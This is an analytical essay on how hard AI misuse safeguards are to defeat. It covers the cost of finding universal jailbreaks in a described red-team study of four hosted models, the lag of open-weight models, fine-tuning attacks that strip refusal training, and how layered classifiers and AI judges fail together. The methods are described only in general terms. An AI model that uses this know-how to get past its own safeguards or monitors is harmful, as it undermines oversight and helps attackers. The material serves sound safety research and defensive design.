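In September 1998, the United Kingdom limited the number of paracetamol tablets that a shop could sell in one pack. Paracetamol is a common painkiller that can be fatal in overdose. Customers could easily get around the limit by going to another shop. Hawton and colleagues (*BMJ*, 2013) compared deaths in England and Wales before and after the change, allowing for the existing trend. They estimated 17 fewer deaths from paracetamol poisoning per quarter, a fall of 43%, or about 765 fewer over eleven years. Registrations for liver transplants because of paracetamol fell by 61%, though the number of transplants did not clearly fall.

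The study had no control group, so other changes around 1998 may have contributed. Still, the small obstacle seems to have saved many lives, because deaths from other kinds of poisoning did not rise to make up the difference, as they would have if people had simply switched.

Limits on pseudoephedrine had a more mixed result. Some cold medicines contain this decongestant, which illegal laboratories can turn into methamphetamine. In the mid-2000s, American states and then the federal government moved these medicines behind the counter and limited how much each customer could buy. Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2014), in *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?*, used the laws' different dates to estimate their effect. They found that the number of methamphetamine laboratories in a state fell by 36%, but saw little sign that people used less of the drug. The rules hindered people who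 bought their ingredients at a pharmacy, while large producers had other suppliers. In terms of the invented example, the laws stopped many of the 990 and left the ten to provide most of the supply.

In an earlier action aimed at large producers, American authorities shut down two major suppliers of methamphetamine ingredients in 1995. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, found that the drug's price tripled, its purity fell from 90% to 20%, and related hospital admissions dropped by half. But the price returned to normal within four months, and purity and admissions were nearly back to their earlier levels within eighteen. Determined producers with money at stake had found other sources of the ingredients.

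These cases support the idea that small obstacles stop many people, but also show where it fails. Many overdoses are impulsive, and a person in crisis who meets an obstacle may not look for a way around it before the crisis passes. Some AI misuse may be like this, for instance when someone asks a chatbot about bombs in a moment of anger. A gang that lives on extortion, or a group that has spent months planning an attack, is more like the large methamphetamine producers.

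A second difference is that a jailbreak is text, so once one person has found it, others can copy it without repeating the work. People who want more tablets than a pack contains each have to make the extra trip to the pharmacy themselves.

### Paying once and paying every time

The cost of beating a safeguard therefore has two parts. There is the one-off cost of finding a way past it, F, and the cost that every user pays on every occasion, u. If n people share a universal jailbreak, the average cost for each of them is

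F/n + u

Suppose that a jailbreak takes $20,000 worth of work to find. This one-off cost, F, is $2,000 each if ten criminals share it and $2 each if 10,000 people do. In practice the finder, who may be a curious user with no harmful aim, usually bears all of F and everyone else bears none of it. Publishing a jailbreak can therefore remove friction that took a developer months to build. Users still face u, which includes the trouble of getting an account, passing an identity check and risking detection with each request.

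Developers also learn what to fix when a jailbreak is published. FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* used public jailbreaks mainly as a source of ideas and rebuilt them for its tests, because companies quickly patch exact prompts that circulate widely. A copied prompt may therefore stop working soon after it becomes popular, and anyone who finds it after that needs enough skill to adapt it. Criminals who keep a jailbreak to themselves can expect it to work for longer, but they have fewer people to share the effort of developing it.

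The developer of an open-weight model has no such remedy. Once someone has posted a copy without the refusal training, other people need little beyond the computing power to run it.

The same distinction matters for hardware safeguards. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose fitting AI chips with a small processor and a tamper-resistant enclosure, so that a company or country could prove it is keeping to agreed limits on AI development. The attacker here is often the owner of the chips. Under the heading "How Secure is Secure Enough?", they argue that most actors, in most circumstances, should lose more than they gain by getting around the system, but that it does not have to withstand every attack.

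How much effort physical tampering takes depends on what the attacker wants. To steal secret data, he may need to break into only one device. To escape a licensing rule, he may have to modify thousands or even millions of chips, each of which takes equipment and time and may break. A state that found a software flaw, however, might be able to exploit it on all its chips at once. Petrie and Aarne make a similar point about a design in which a chip can't run without a secret copy of its firmware, the low-level software that operates it. One dishonest employee could leak the firmware, which would then unlock every device.

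They also concede that states can probably defeat the best existing enclosures, and that the cost per device is hard to estimate. Their historical example is weak. They credit the Biological Weapons Convention with making secret violations harder through surprise inspections, but the convention has no inspection system of its own, and the Soviet Union ran a vast secret weapons programme for years after signing it. A state that values a weapon highly and expects not to be caught will put up with a lot of friction.

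A safeguard that takes a lot of effort to defeat the first time therefore protects a system only until somebody shares the solution. Safeguards hold up better after a solution is published if each user must repeat the effort, such as by passing an identity check or getting past a monitor that keeps learning.

### The price of a jailbreak in July 2026

FAR.AI's study estimated the one-off cost in dollars. In June and July 2026, its testers attacked the leading models of four companies: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5. All four are hosted, and the testers reached them through the companies' APIs.

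*AI Security Leaderboard* used 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half were technical requests that outside experts had reviewed, and half were simpler requests with an obviously harmful purpose. The testers also assembled 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly adapted from public sources, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. They tried 1,000 random combinations and 500 that an experienced red-teamer built by hand.

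To save money, the testers worked in three stages. They first tried each combination on eight requests per domain. If it worked on at least half of those in a domain, they tried it on 24 new ones, and if it worked on at least half of those too, they tried it on all 72. They called a jailbreak universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of the full set in at least one domain. An answer counted as a success only if it satisfied three automated graders, which checked that it complied with the request, stayed on the subject and contained enough of the harmful content.

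| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by an expert | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found |

The average cost is the money spent attacking a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. Going by these figures, FAR.AI spent roughly $3,700 on the random search against Grok and $5,000 on the one against Gemini.

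Expertise made universal jailbreaks of Grok and Gemini much easier to find. Testers choosing combinations at random needed about 16 for each universal jailbreak of Grok and 56 for each one of Gemini, while the expert needed 1.3 and 2.2. He mostly exploited the same weaknesses as random search but more efficiently, since both did best in the same domains. Against Claude and GPT, he found no more universal jailbreaks than random search did.

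Even the weakest safeguards in the study stopped nearly every request from users who had no jailbreak and only asked repeatedly. The testers sent each request ten times and counted it as answered if the model complied even once. Grok answered 15 of the 360 requests, Gemini and GPT one each, and Claude none. The safeguards were much less effective against someone willing to assemble the tools for a jailbreak and spend $58.

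#### How the estimates work

An average can mislead, because an attacker needs only one jailbreak, and ten successes may be versions of the same idea. FAR.AI therefore also estimated what a careful attacker would spend to find his first. This attacker tests one combination at a time on eight requests. If it works on at least half, he tests it on more, up to 103 in all, and he stops when he has one that passes. A standard statistical calculation gives 103 as the sample he needs to tell a jailbreak that works 85% of the time from one that works 75% of the time, with a 5% risk of accepting a bad one and a 20% risk of rejecting a good one.

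In simplified notation, the estimate is

cost = a × [8 + s × (103 − 8)] × (N/W) × R

Here a is the average price of sending one request, and s is the average chance that a combination passes the first, cheap test. The part in square brackets is the average number of requests sent for each combination. N is the number of combinations tested, and W is the sum of their chances of passing both tests, so the attacker can expect to try N/W combinations before one passes both. R corrects for near-duplicates. It equals 1 if the successful jailbreaks are all distinct and rises as they become more similar.

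By this method, a universal jailbreak outside biology costs between $102 and $206 for Grok 4.5 and between $307 and $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the domain. In biology, the estimate is above $14,200 for all four models. An attacker who skips the cheap first test pays several times as much in the other domains, up to about $6,200 for a cyber jailbreak of Gemini.

The $14,200 figure is a lower bound for cases where the testers found no universal jailbreaks. W is then zero, and the formula would give an infinite cost. FAR.AI replaces W with about 3, because if the expected number of finds had been three or more, the chance of finding none would have been below 5%. If a universal jailbreak exists, an attacker using the same method would probably have to spend at least the resulting amount to find it.

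This bound depends on the length of the search as well as the strength of the model. If FAR.AI had tested twice as many combinations and still found nothing, the bound would have doubled without any change in the safeguards. The bound is also the same for every model and domain where the search found nothing, so it cannot show whether Claude is harder to jailbreak than GPT.

#### What the prices leave out

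The ranking of the models is more reliable than the dollar estimates. When FAR.AI varied the assumptions behind its formula, the estimates changed considerably, but Grok was always cheapest, followed by Gemini, with the other two well above them. The automated graders agreed with human judges on 89% of 600 sample answers. They wrongly counted 2.3% of failures as successes and missed 23.6% of real successes, so the true number of jailbreaks is probably higher than the study reports.

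The tests also left out attacks that adapt to a model's replies. These cost more to run, but *AI Security Leaderboard* notes that they can be especially effective against the best-defended models. The failure to find a universal jailbreak of Claude or GPT therefore shows only that they withstood the kinds of fixed attacks tested. The testers also didn't check whether the harmful answers were accurate or how much they would help someone trying to use them. A universal jailbreak for explosives is a serious safeguard failure, but its price does not measure the cost of making a bomb.

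The prices also apply only to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools. They include the companies' charges for processing requests, but not the labour of building the tools or the expert's time. A novice starting from nothing would face a higher cost, while someone given a working jailbreak would avoid the search. Government institutes have instead measured the hours an expert needs, and a later section covers their results.

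FAR.AI measured one part of c in the attacker's calculation, the one-off cost of finding a jailbreak. It did not measure how likely a company is to notice a customer who sends thousands of harmful requests, or what happens to that customer afterwards. Two models that cost the same to jailbreak could therefore carry very different risks for the attacker if one company watches its accounts closely and the other does not.

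## Other models an attacker can use, and the time safeguards buy

An attacker who can't get past one model's safeguards can take the same request to another. They may choose a hosted model that is easier to jailbreak, or download an open-weight model and remove its refusal training. This is the strongest objection to relying on safeguards that only slow attackers down. A developer may spend months making its model harder to misuse, but that work protects people only if the model can help an attacker in ways that no unguarded model can.

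Uren (2026) raised the objection in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, writing about Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability that Anthropic had released only to selected organisations. He agreed with the cybersecurity agencies of five English-speaking countries that nobody could keep such abilities out of malicious hands any longer, and that organisations had to prepare.

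### Counterfactual risk

The objection concerns a model's counterfactual risk, also known as marginal risk:

counterfactual risk = harm with this model − harm with the next best available tool

Counterfactual risk extends the idea of uplift from what one person can do to the total harm that everyone does.

An attacker's next best tool need not be an AI model. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) points out that researchers can already, without such a model, find many of the bugs that Mythos finds. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, add that free programs have for years found software flaws on a scale no human could match. Comparing a new model with an unaided human hacker will therefore overstate the model's risk.

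Suppose criminals would do $10 million of damage a month with a model if it had no safeguards. If they use it for something every model can do, such as writing a convincing phishing email, they would do nearly as much damage with another model. The counterfactual risk is close to zero, so even perfect safeguards would prevent very little damage.

Now suppose that only the leading model has the capability, and that the next best tool would let the criminals do $2 million of damage a month. The counterfactual risk is then $8 million a month. A safeguard that stops half the criminals from using the model prevents $4 million of damage a month rather than $5 million, because those it stops use the other tool instead.

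In a third case, only the leading model has the capability today, but open-weight models will have it in six months. The counterfactual risk is $8 million a month for six months and about zero after that, so safeguards can save at most $48 million. They only have to hold for those six months, because an attacker gains nothing by breaking them once open-weight models have the same capability.

The formula can mislead when several developers use it at once. If two unguarded models have the same dangerous capability, each has a counterfactual risk of zero, because criminals could use the other. If only one developer added safeguards, nothing would change, but if both did, much of the harm would stop. The first unguarded model released with a new dangerous capability carries nearly all the counterfactual risk and makes every other developer's safeguards less valuable.

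Switching models also takes some effort, which may stop an impulsive user. The most capable open-weight models are too large for an ordinary home computer. GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. An attacker can rent the computing power, but that costs money and may leave a record. These obstacles would stop few organised criminals.

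### How far behind open-weight models are

How long a safeguard on a hosted model stays useful depends largely on how soon an open-weight model can do the same things as the hosted one. The best open-weight models are about three months behind the best hosted ones overall. In its most recent ranking, the research group Epoch AI put them six to seven months behind in hacking.

The three-month figure comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). Raschka used an index that scores models released at different times on a common scale, and found when a publicly available closed model had first reached the best open-weight score. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Claude Fable 5.1, a closed model, had reached that score 93 days earlier.

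That gap grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out. It was only 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November. The 64-day figure is more useful for planning defences because it is how long the public waited for a downloadable model at Fable 5.1's level. The lag at release had been 95 days for Kimi K3 and 130 for DeepSeek-R1.

The figure for hacking comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which Epoch AI published in October 2026. It uses an index of cyber capabilities alone, on which GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model. The two figures differ in subject, and also in date, because Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights were not yet public in October.

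Open-weight models can lag closed ones by less in hacking than in other subjects. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that GLM-5.2, an earlier Z.ai model released in June 2026, resembled a closed model from December 2025 overall but matched one from February 2026 in hacking. Developers can also train models for this skill. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find software flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

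The measured gap also depends on the type of test. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2 for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). On 70 short tasks, the model was four months behind the leading closed models. It was nearly seven months behind at attacking a simulated company network, a 32-step job that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI gives the second result less weight because it rests on fewer tests. For most of 2025, AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months.

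Open-weight models may also look better than they are on tests with public questions. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put them four to six months behind on those tests, but eight to ten months behind on tests with private questions. One likely reason is that developers can prepare for questions they have seen.

Finally, the length of the lag depends on which closed models count. Raschka counted only those open to the public, and he notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If they did, counting from the first private model to reach those scores would give a longer lag, and defenders with access to that model would have more time.

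In the newest result for hacking, open-weight models trail closed ones by about five months. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found similar ability in an open-weight model downloadable since November and a closed model from June. Based on these figures, a reasonable guess is that a new hacking ability stays out of open-weight models for roughly half a year, though it could easily be less. There is no comparable series of measurements for biology.

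### The adaptation buffer

If a restriction lasts only months, its value depends on what defenders do in the meantime. Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls this period an "adaptation buffer". It starts when people can foresee what attackers will be able to do with AI and ends when that capability becomes widely available. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) had already argued that restricting capabilities was not enough and that society also had to adapt to them.

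She assumes that misuse requires a fixed level of capability. Someone who wants to hack a power grid needs a model good enough for that grid, and it doesn't matter to him whether a better model exists. This is broadly right, though defenders can raise the level he needs by using better models to strengthen the grid.

The next premise is that any fixed level of AI capability gets cheaper to reach over time. According to Toner, a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming chip a couple of years later. Open-weight models lag only a short time behind the most capable models, which supports her claim.

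A permanent ban would therefore have to cover more and more people. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needs less uranium every year. At first, governments would only have to watch large stocks and enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. She concludes that a lasting ban on dangerous AI capabilities would be ineffective and a threat to freedom.

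The last premise is that defenders can do something useful with the time. Toner's suggestions include preparing the operators of critical infrastructure for AI-driven attacks, screening orders for synthetic DNA, and stockpiling protective equipment. She offers these as illustrations and says she is not an expert in either field. A later section covers how to divide such work.

Toner sees two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay the open release of dangerous capabilities, which moves its end. Researchers can also forecast those capabilities sooner, which moves its beginning. For example, a company that tests whether its models help novices make biological weapons can spot a worrying trend before the models become fully capable. Technical safeguards help developers delay open release, because they let a company offer a model to many customers while making it harder for attackers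 to use.

#### What the time is worth

A simple model shows why the last premise matters. Suppose that defenders can end the extra damage from a new capability by doing a fixed amount of work. The number of months for which they are exposed is

s + w − b

where s is how many months they wait before starting, w is how long the work takes, and b is the length of the buffer. If the result is negative, they finish early and are never exposed.

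In the earlier example, the extra damage is $8 million a month and the buffer is six months. If the defenders' work also takes six months and they start at once, they suffer no extra damage. Without a buffer, they would have suffered $48 million. But if they wait until criminals have the capability, the restriction only delays that $48 million of damage by six months.

Real defences become ready at different times, so the damage would fall gradually. The calculation is still useful for judging the three main objections to Toner's argument.

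One risk is that the buffer may be too short. If the work takes nine months instead of six, defenders are exposed for three months and lose $24 million. Toner accepts that this could happen, for example if a new technique suddenly makes models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking, or if infrastructure operators find it very hard to change their practices. She is pessimistic about society's chances if several threats arrive within a few years.

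Another objection is that the restriction may keep the tool from defenders too. If they need twelve months without the new model, a six-month buffer leaves them exposed for six months, the same as if there had been no restriction and they had full access to the model. The journalists Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai, when it launched GLM-5.3, argued that advanced defensive tools should be available to small security teams and developers of open-source software, rather than reserved for a limited number of users of closed models. The company had a commercial interest in saying so, but the point is sound. A restriction helps most if many defenders can still use the model, which requires access checks that small organisations can pass.

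The third objection is that the time may go unused. Kapoor and Narayanan think that restriction can buy a few months at most, and they agree with Toner that the priority should be resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. But they describe the US government's record on resilience as underwhelming. Strengthening schools, hospitals and power grids requires legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies. Restricting a few AI companies takes only an order from the executive branch, and it can look like a solution in itself. This is a strong objection to relying on restriction alone, but a weaker one to a short delay, which Kapoor and Narayanan accept could help defenders if the government handles it well.

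#### A buffer in practice

Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and considered it the first model able to build sophisticated attacks on software from start to finish without human help. Through Project Glasswing, the company gave it to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a head start. The head start ended in August, when Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3. In the paper's tests, simple techniques defeated that model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but AISI had also found that safeguards hardly hindered its tests of two earlier Chinese open-weight models.

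So the buffer lasted between four and five months, and some defenders used it. It is harder to say whether they used it well, because finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until the supplier has written a fix and users have installed it.

The delay between publishing a software fix and delivering it to users can be dangerous. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, studied Firefox fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for about $1,000 each. Defenders who repair software in the open may therefore show attackers where to look, so they need to deliver each fix quickly. Mozilla can send updates over the internet, but a hospital with old equipment may take much longer to install fixes.

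In October 2026, researchers disclosed a run of critical software flaws. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) describes this as the moment when the cyber risks of AI models began to materialise. He also thinks that emergency responders' heavy workload may be a sign that the system is working, as more people join the effort to repair the internet. The number of disclosed flaws would rise whether defenders were using their time well or attackers were catching up, so it can't be used to tell which is happening.

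### Safeguards that survive a download

The buffer would last longer if open-weight models could carry safeguards that users couldn't remove, but most attempts to build them have failed quickly. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that a few hundred steps of fine-tuning, or further training, were consistently enough to undo earlier techniques. O'Brien and colleagues instead tried removing dangerous knowledge from the training data before the model could learn it.

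The researchers trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). One model learned from unfiltered text. For the others, a program searched every document for terms associated with biological threats. The strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two of these terms, about 8% of the total. A milder version used a small classifier in the last phase of training to keep flagged documents that were harmless, such as ordinary biology papers. Even with the classifier, filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

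O'Brien and colleagues measured what the models had learned with a public test of biology knowledge that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Each question has four possible answers, so random guessing should score 25%, but always picking the longest answer would score 46%. The researchers therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also ran a harder version that never showed the model the options side by side.

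On the harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance, and their general knowledge and common sense did not noticeably decline. The researchers then simulated an attack by fine-tuning the models on text about biological threats. The filtered models still resisted substantially after 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much training as the best earlier safeguards could withstand. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text didn't restore the knowledge either, although it soon disabled circuit breaking, a rival technique that scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous subjects.

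This is good evidence that a model can't easily reveal what it never learned, but weaker evidence about protection in practice. The attack took about 17 hours on two advanced chips, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that someone who can manage that much fine-tuning could probably continue for longer at little extra cost. They think good training material would be harder to get than more computing time. The test and its accompanying texts cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous texts might require rarer expertise, though nobody knows how much of an obstacle this would be.

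The filtered models could also answer questions about dangerous information when given a passage that contained the answer. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both supplied the passage and fine-tuned the model. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right passage may not need the model much, so the safeguard's failure could add little risk. That depends on the attacker, since a novice might find a paper and still need help to understand it.

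The models were small and less capable than other open-weight models of their size, and the tests covered only facts about biology. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a small share of the training documents. When other researchers filtered out toxic language, their models sometimes became easier to jailbreak. Filtering out hacking ability is probably hard too, because hacking draws on the same programming skills that make a model useful.

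Leading open-weight models in 2026 still had weak protection against tampering. Z.ai told reporters that it had trained GLM-5.3 to reject malicious tasks and added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work. People who download the model can usually remove these protections. AISI sees promise in combining measures, but says "no current approach guarantees safety".

### The case for and against open release

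AISI lists several benefits of open-weight models. A hospital can run one on its own computers without sending patient records to an AI company. A business can adapt the model to its needs, and no provider can change or withdraw it later. Safety researchers can study the weights directly, which some of AISI's work requires. Open-weight models are also cheaper. A long attempt at the simulated network attack cost about $85 with a leading closed model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. These lower prices save money for both attackers and defenders who test their own networks.

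The main argument against open release is that it is permanent, because a developer can't repair or withdraw copies that people have already downloaded. Equal access to a model also doesn't mean that attackers and defenders benefit equally. Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024) observe in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* that exploiting an existing weakness usually takes less planning and coordination than defending a whole system.

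Counterfactual risk helps show which releases deserve the most caution. If people can already download an equally capable model, releasing another adds little danger, and its developer has a good case for doing so. The case is much weaker for the first open-weight model with a new dangerous capability, because after its release, safeguards on closed models no longer delay attackers' access to that capability. Even a modest delay in releasing such a model could be valuable, provided that defenders get access first. Z.ai took a step in this direction when it gave GLM-5.3 to selected security partners and held back the weights for two weeks. Two weeks is enough time to test a model's safeguards, but hardly enough for a hospital to replace vulnerable software.

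## Defence in depth and how layers combine

Safeguards on a hosted model may have to hold for half a year, until open-weight models catch up, and no single safeguard is likely to last that long against every attacker. Developers therefore use several at once. How much this helps depends on whether the safeguards fail against the same attacks or different ones.

### What counts as a layer

Defence in depth loosely means any set of different safeguards that back each other up. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's glossary entry *Defense-in-depth* gives a stricter definition, in which the layers must be independent and "no single layer, no matter how robust, is exclusively relied upon".

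The simplest form of redundancy is having copies of the same measure. A reactor with two identical cooling pumps can survive a worn bearing in one of them, but a design fault could stop both. Similarly, if a company runs the same classifier on two servers, the service keeps running when one server crashes, but a jailbreak that gets past one copy will almost certainly get past the other.

A measure adds a layer to defence in depth only if it can stop or limit an attack that has already got past the other measures. Suppose a company watermarks its images, blocks questions about nerve agents and locks its server room. These measures deal with three different dangers, so together they don't amount to defence in depth. Someone who gets past the block on nerve agent questions never encounters the watermark or the lock.

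### Trenches, reactors and computer networks

The term comes from the First World War. The NRC's *Defense in Depth*, a short history by Thomas Wellock, explains that the French and German armies dug deep networks of trenches so that an enemy who broke through the front line would meet more defences behind it. In the Second World War, the engineers responsible for the plutonium reactors at Hanford, Washington, borrowed the military language. Their "lines of defense" included sealed fuel rods, shielding walls, backup cooling and a last-resort shutdown device that would have destroyed the reactor to save its operators. The phrase "defense in depth" seems to have entered nuclear work in 1958, and a 1965 letter to Congress applied it to civilian reactors.

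*Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), by advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, divides defence in depth into five levels. First, careful design prevents faults. Second, control systems detect and correct the faults that still occur. Third, safety systems contain the accidents that designers foresaw. Fourth, staff try to limit accidents that the designers did not foresee. Fifth, emergency services protect people outside the plant. If one level fails, the next takes over, and the advisers call the independence of the levels a key element.

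The same document forbids operators to keep running a plant with one element of defence missing just because others remain. It also forbids them to use plans for managing a severe accident "to excuse design deficiencies at prior levels". By the same reasoning, an AI company should not leave a known hole in its classifier just because it can ban people who exploit it.

Many AI safeguards correspond to only one or two of these levels. Refusal training, input classifiers and output classifiers are all meant to prevent a harmful answer from reaching the user. *The application of Defence in Depth in nuclear security* similarly observes that the fences and walls around nuclear sites are not independent layers, because they all detect or delay an intruder and need guards to respond. Likewise, a system that flags suspicious accounts needs somebody to investigate them. Legal and social defences, which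 a later section covers, come closer to the outer levels of the nuclear scheme.

Computer security is a closer precedent for AI than nuclear safety is, because it also has to defend against human opponents. *Securing AI Through Defense in Depth*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, gives the example of a thief with an employee's password. The password is not enough if the system also checks which device the thief is using, whether it is on the company's network and whether the employee has clearance. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) recommends that AI developers follow this approach by using several independent measures for each of their most important safety tasks.

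### The Swiss cheese picture

The psychologist James Reason compared safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, or weaknesses, and an accident happens only when the holes in every slice line up. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) cites this comparison to explain how Anthropic's classifiers work together, and Bengio and colleagues use a similar diagram in their 2025 update.

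The picture suits accidents better than attacks. In an accident, the holes line up only by chance, but an attacker searches for a way through them. The online essay *When is defense in depth unhelpful?* (OscarD, 2025) points out that an intelligent opponent can probe every layer and aim for the weakest point in each. If the opponent is skilled enough, getting through several weak layers may take hardly more effort than getting through one. A layer's miss rate against a collection of old jailbreaks can therefore be far lower than its miss rate against someone who is trying to beat it.

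### Multiplying the miss rates

Suppose that three layers each miss 20% of attacks, and that a failure in one says nothing about whether the others will fail. The share of attacks that gets past all three is

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 0.8%

Multiplying failure rates in this way can give a very low combined rate. ARI calculates that five layers, each with a 90% chance of stopping an attack, would let through only 0.001% of attacks. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) compares one excellent technique that fails 1% of the time with a set of mediocre ones that each fail 10% of the time. Ten mediocre techniques would all fail together only once in ten billion cases. Both calculations explicitly assume that the layers fail independently, and nearly all of the benefit comes from that assumption.

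The Fukushima disaster of 2011 shows what can happen when layers of protection do not fail independently. Gil recounts in *Learning from Fukushima Daiichi* that the reactors shut down automatically when the earthquake struck. The power lines collapsed, so the plant needed its diesel generators to keep the fuel cool. The tsunami then flooded the generators and some of the backup batteries, and three reactors melted down. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one event or technique defeats several layers at once.

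To see the effect on the arithmetic, suppose that 5% of attacks use a technique that defeats all three layers. Each layer still misses 20% of attacks overall, so it must miss about 15.8% of the rest, because 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.158 = 0.20. The share that gets past all three is now

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.158³ ≈ 0.054, or 5.4%

Nearly seven times as many attacks succeed as before. Someone who tested the layers separately would not notice, since each one has the same miss rate as in the first example. Adding a fourth layer with the same weakness would hardly help, while reducing the shared weakness would help a great deal:

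| Design (each layer misses 20%) | Attacks that get through |
|---|---|
| Three layers with unrelated failures | 0.8% |
| Three layers, with 5% of attacks defeating all of them | 5.4% |
| Four layers, with 5% of attacks defeating all of them | 5.1% |
| Three layers, with 1% of attacks defeating all of them | 1.7% |

For two layers, there is an exact formula that works for any amount of overlap. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give it as

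joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two layers' miss rates, and ρ is the correlation between their failures. Suppose each layer misses 20% of attacks. If their failures are unrelated, ρ is 0 and both layers miss the same attack 4% of the time. If ρ is 0.5, this rises to 12%. If ρ is 1, the layers always fail together and miss 20%, so the second layer adds nothing.

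### Why AI layers fail together

AI safeguards often have similar training data or are built from related models. Developers train language models on much of the same text from the internet, so a kind of request that is rare in one model's training data is likely to be rare in another's. A company may also build a classifier by further training one of its own models. Anthropic, for instance, has used versions of Claude to guard other versions of Claude. If developers train several layers on the same collection of known jailbreaks, a new kind of jailbreak will be unfamiliar to all of them.

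Tests of language models on ordinary questions support this explanation. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models often agree when both are wrong, especially if they share a developer or basic design. More accurate models also had more errors in common, so the problem may not disappear as models improve.

Taking a vote among models helps less when they make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models answered correctly, but a majority vote got only 84.3% right, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

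Using models from different companies doesn't eliminate correlated errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and found an average correlation of 0.77. Among human forecasters, the figure is typically between 0.1 and 0.3.

#### Rules and judges

Those tests measured knowledge and forecasting rather than the ability to spot misuse. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) provides more direct evidence from safeguards on AI agents, which can take actions such as deleting a database. Yang gave several safeguards 560 proposed actions that they should have blocked. Some were language models acting as judges, and another was a set of 174 fixed rules that look for patterns in the text of an action.

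Two of the AI judges each missed 10.5% of the dangerous actions. If their failures had been unrelated, about 1.1% of the actions would have got past both, but 5.2% did. The rules alone missed 13.4%, more than either judge. But when Yang paired them with one of those judges, only 1.3% got past both, close to the 1.4% expected if their failures were unrelated.

Yang converts such results into equivalent layers, the number of unrelated layers that would produce the same joint miss rate. On the stricter of two ways of counting misses, a pair of AI judges was equivalent to 1.2 to 1.4 layers, and a judge paired with the rules was equivalent to 1.9 to 2.1. Judges from different companies had no clear advantage over judges from the same company.

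A weak layer isn't enough, even if it differs from the others. The rules missed 53% of a set of actions from areas they didn't cover. When Yang added rules for these areas, the rule layer's own misses fell by a fifth, but the new rules caught nothing that any group of three AI judges had let through. Testing the rule layer alone would have shown an improvement, even though the system as a whole was no safer.

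Nobody was attacking Yang's safeguards, and Yang warns that someone who knew the rules could write an action that matched none of them. The rules and judges might therefore no longer be nearly independent against a determined attacker. Even without an attacker, the sample was too small to prove that they were independent.

#### Layers under attack

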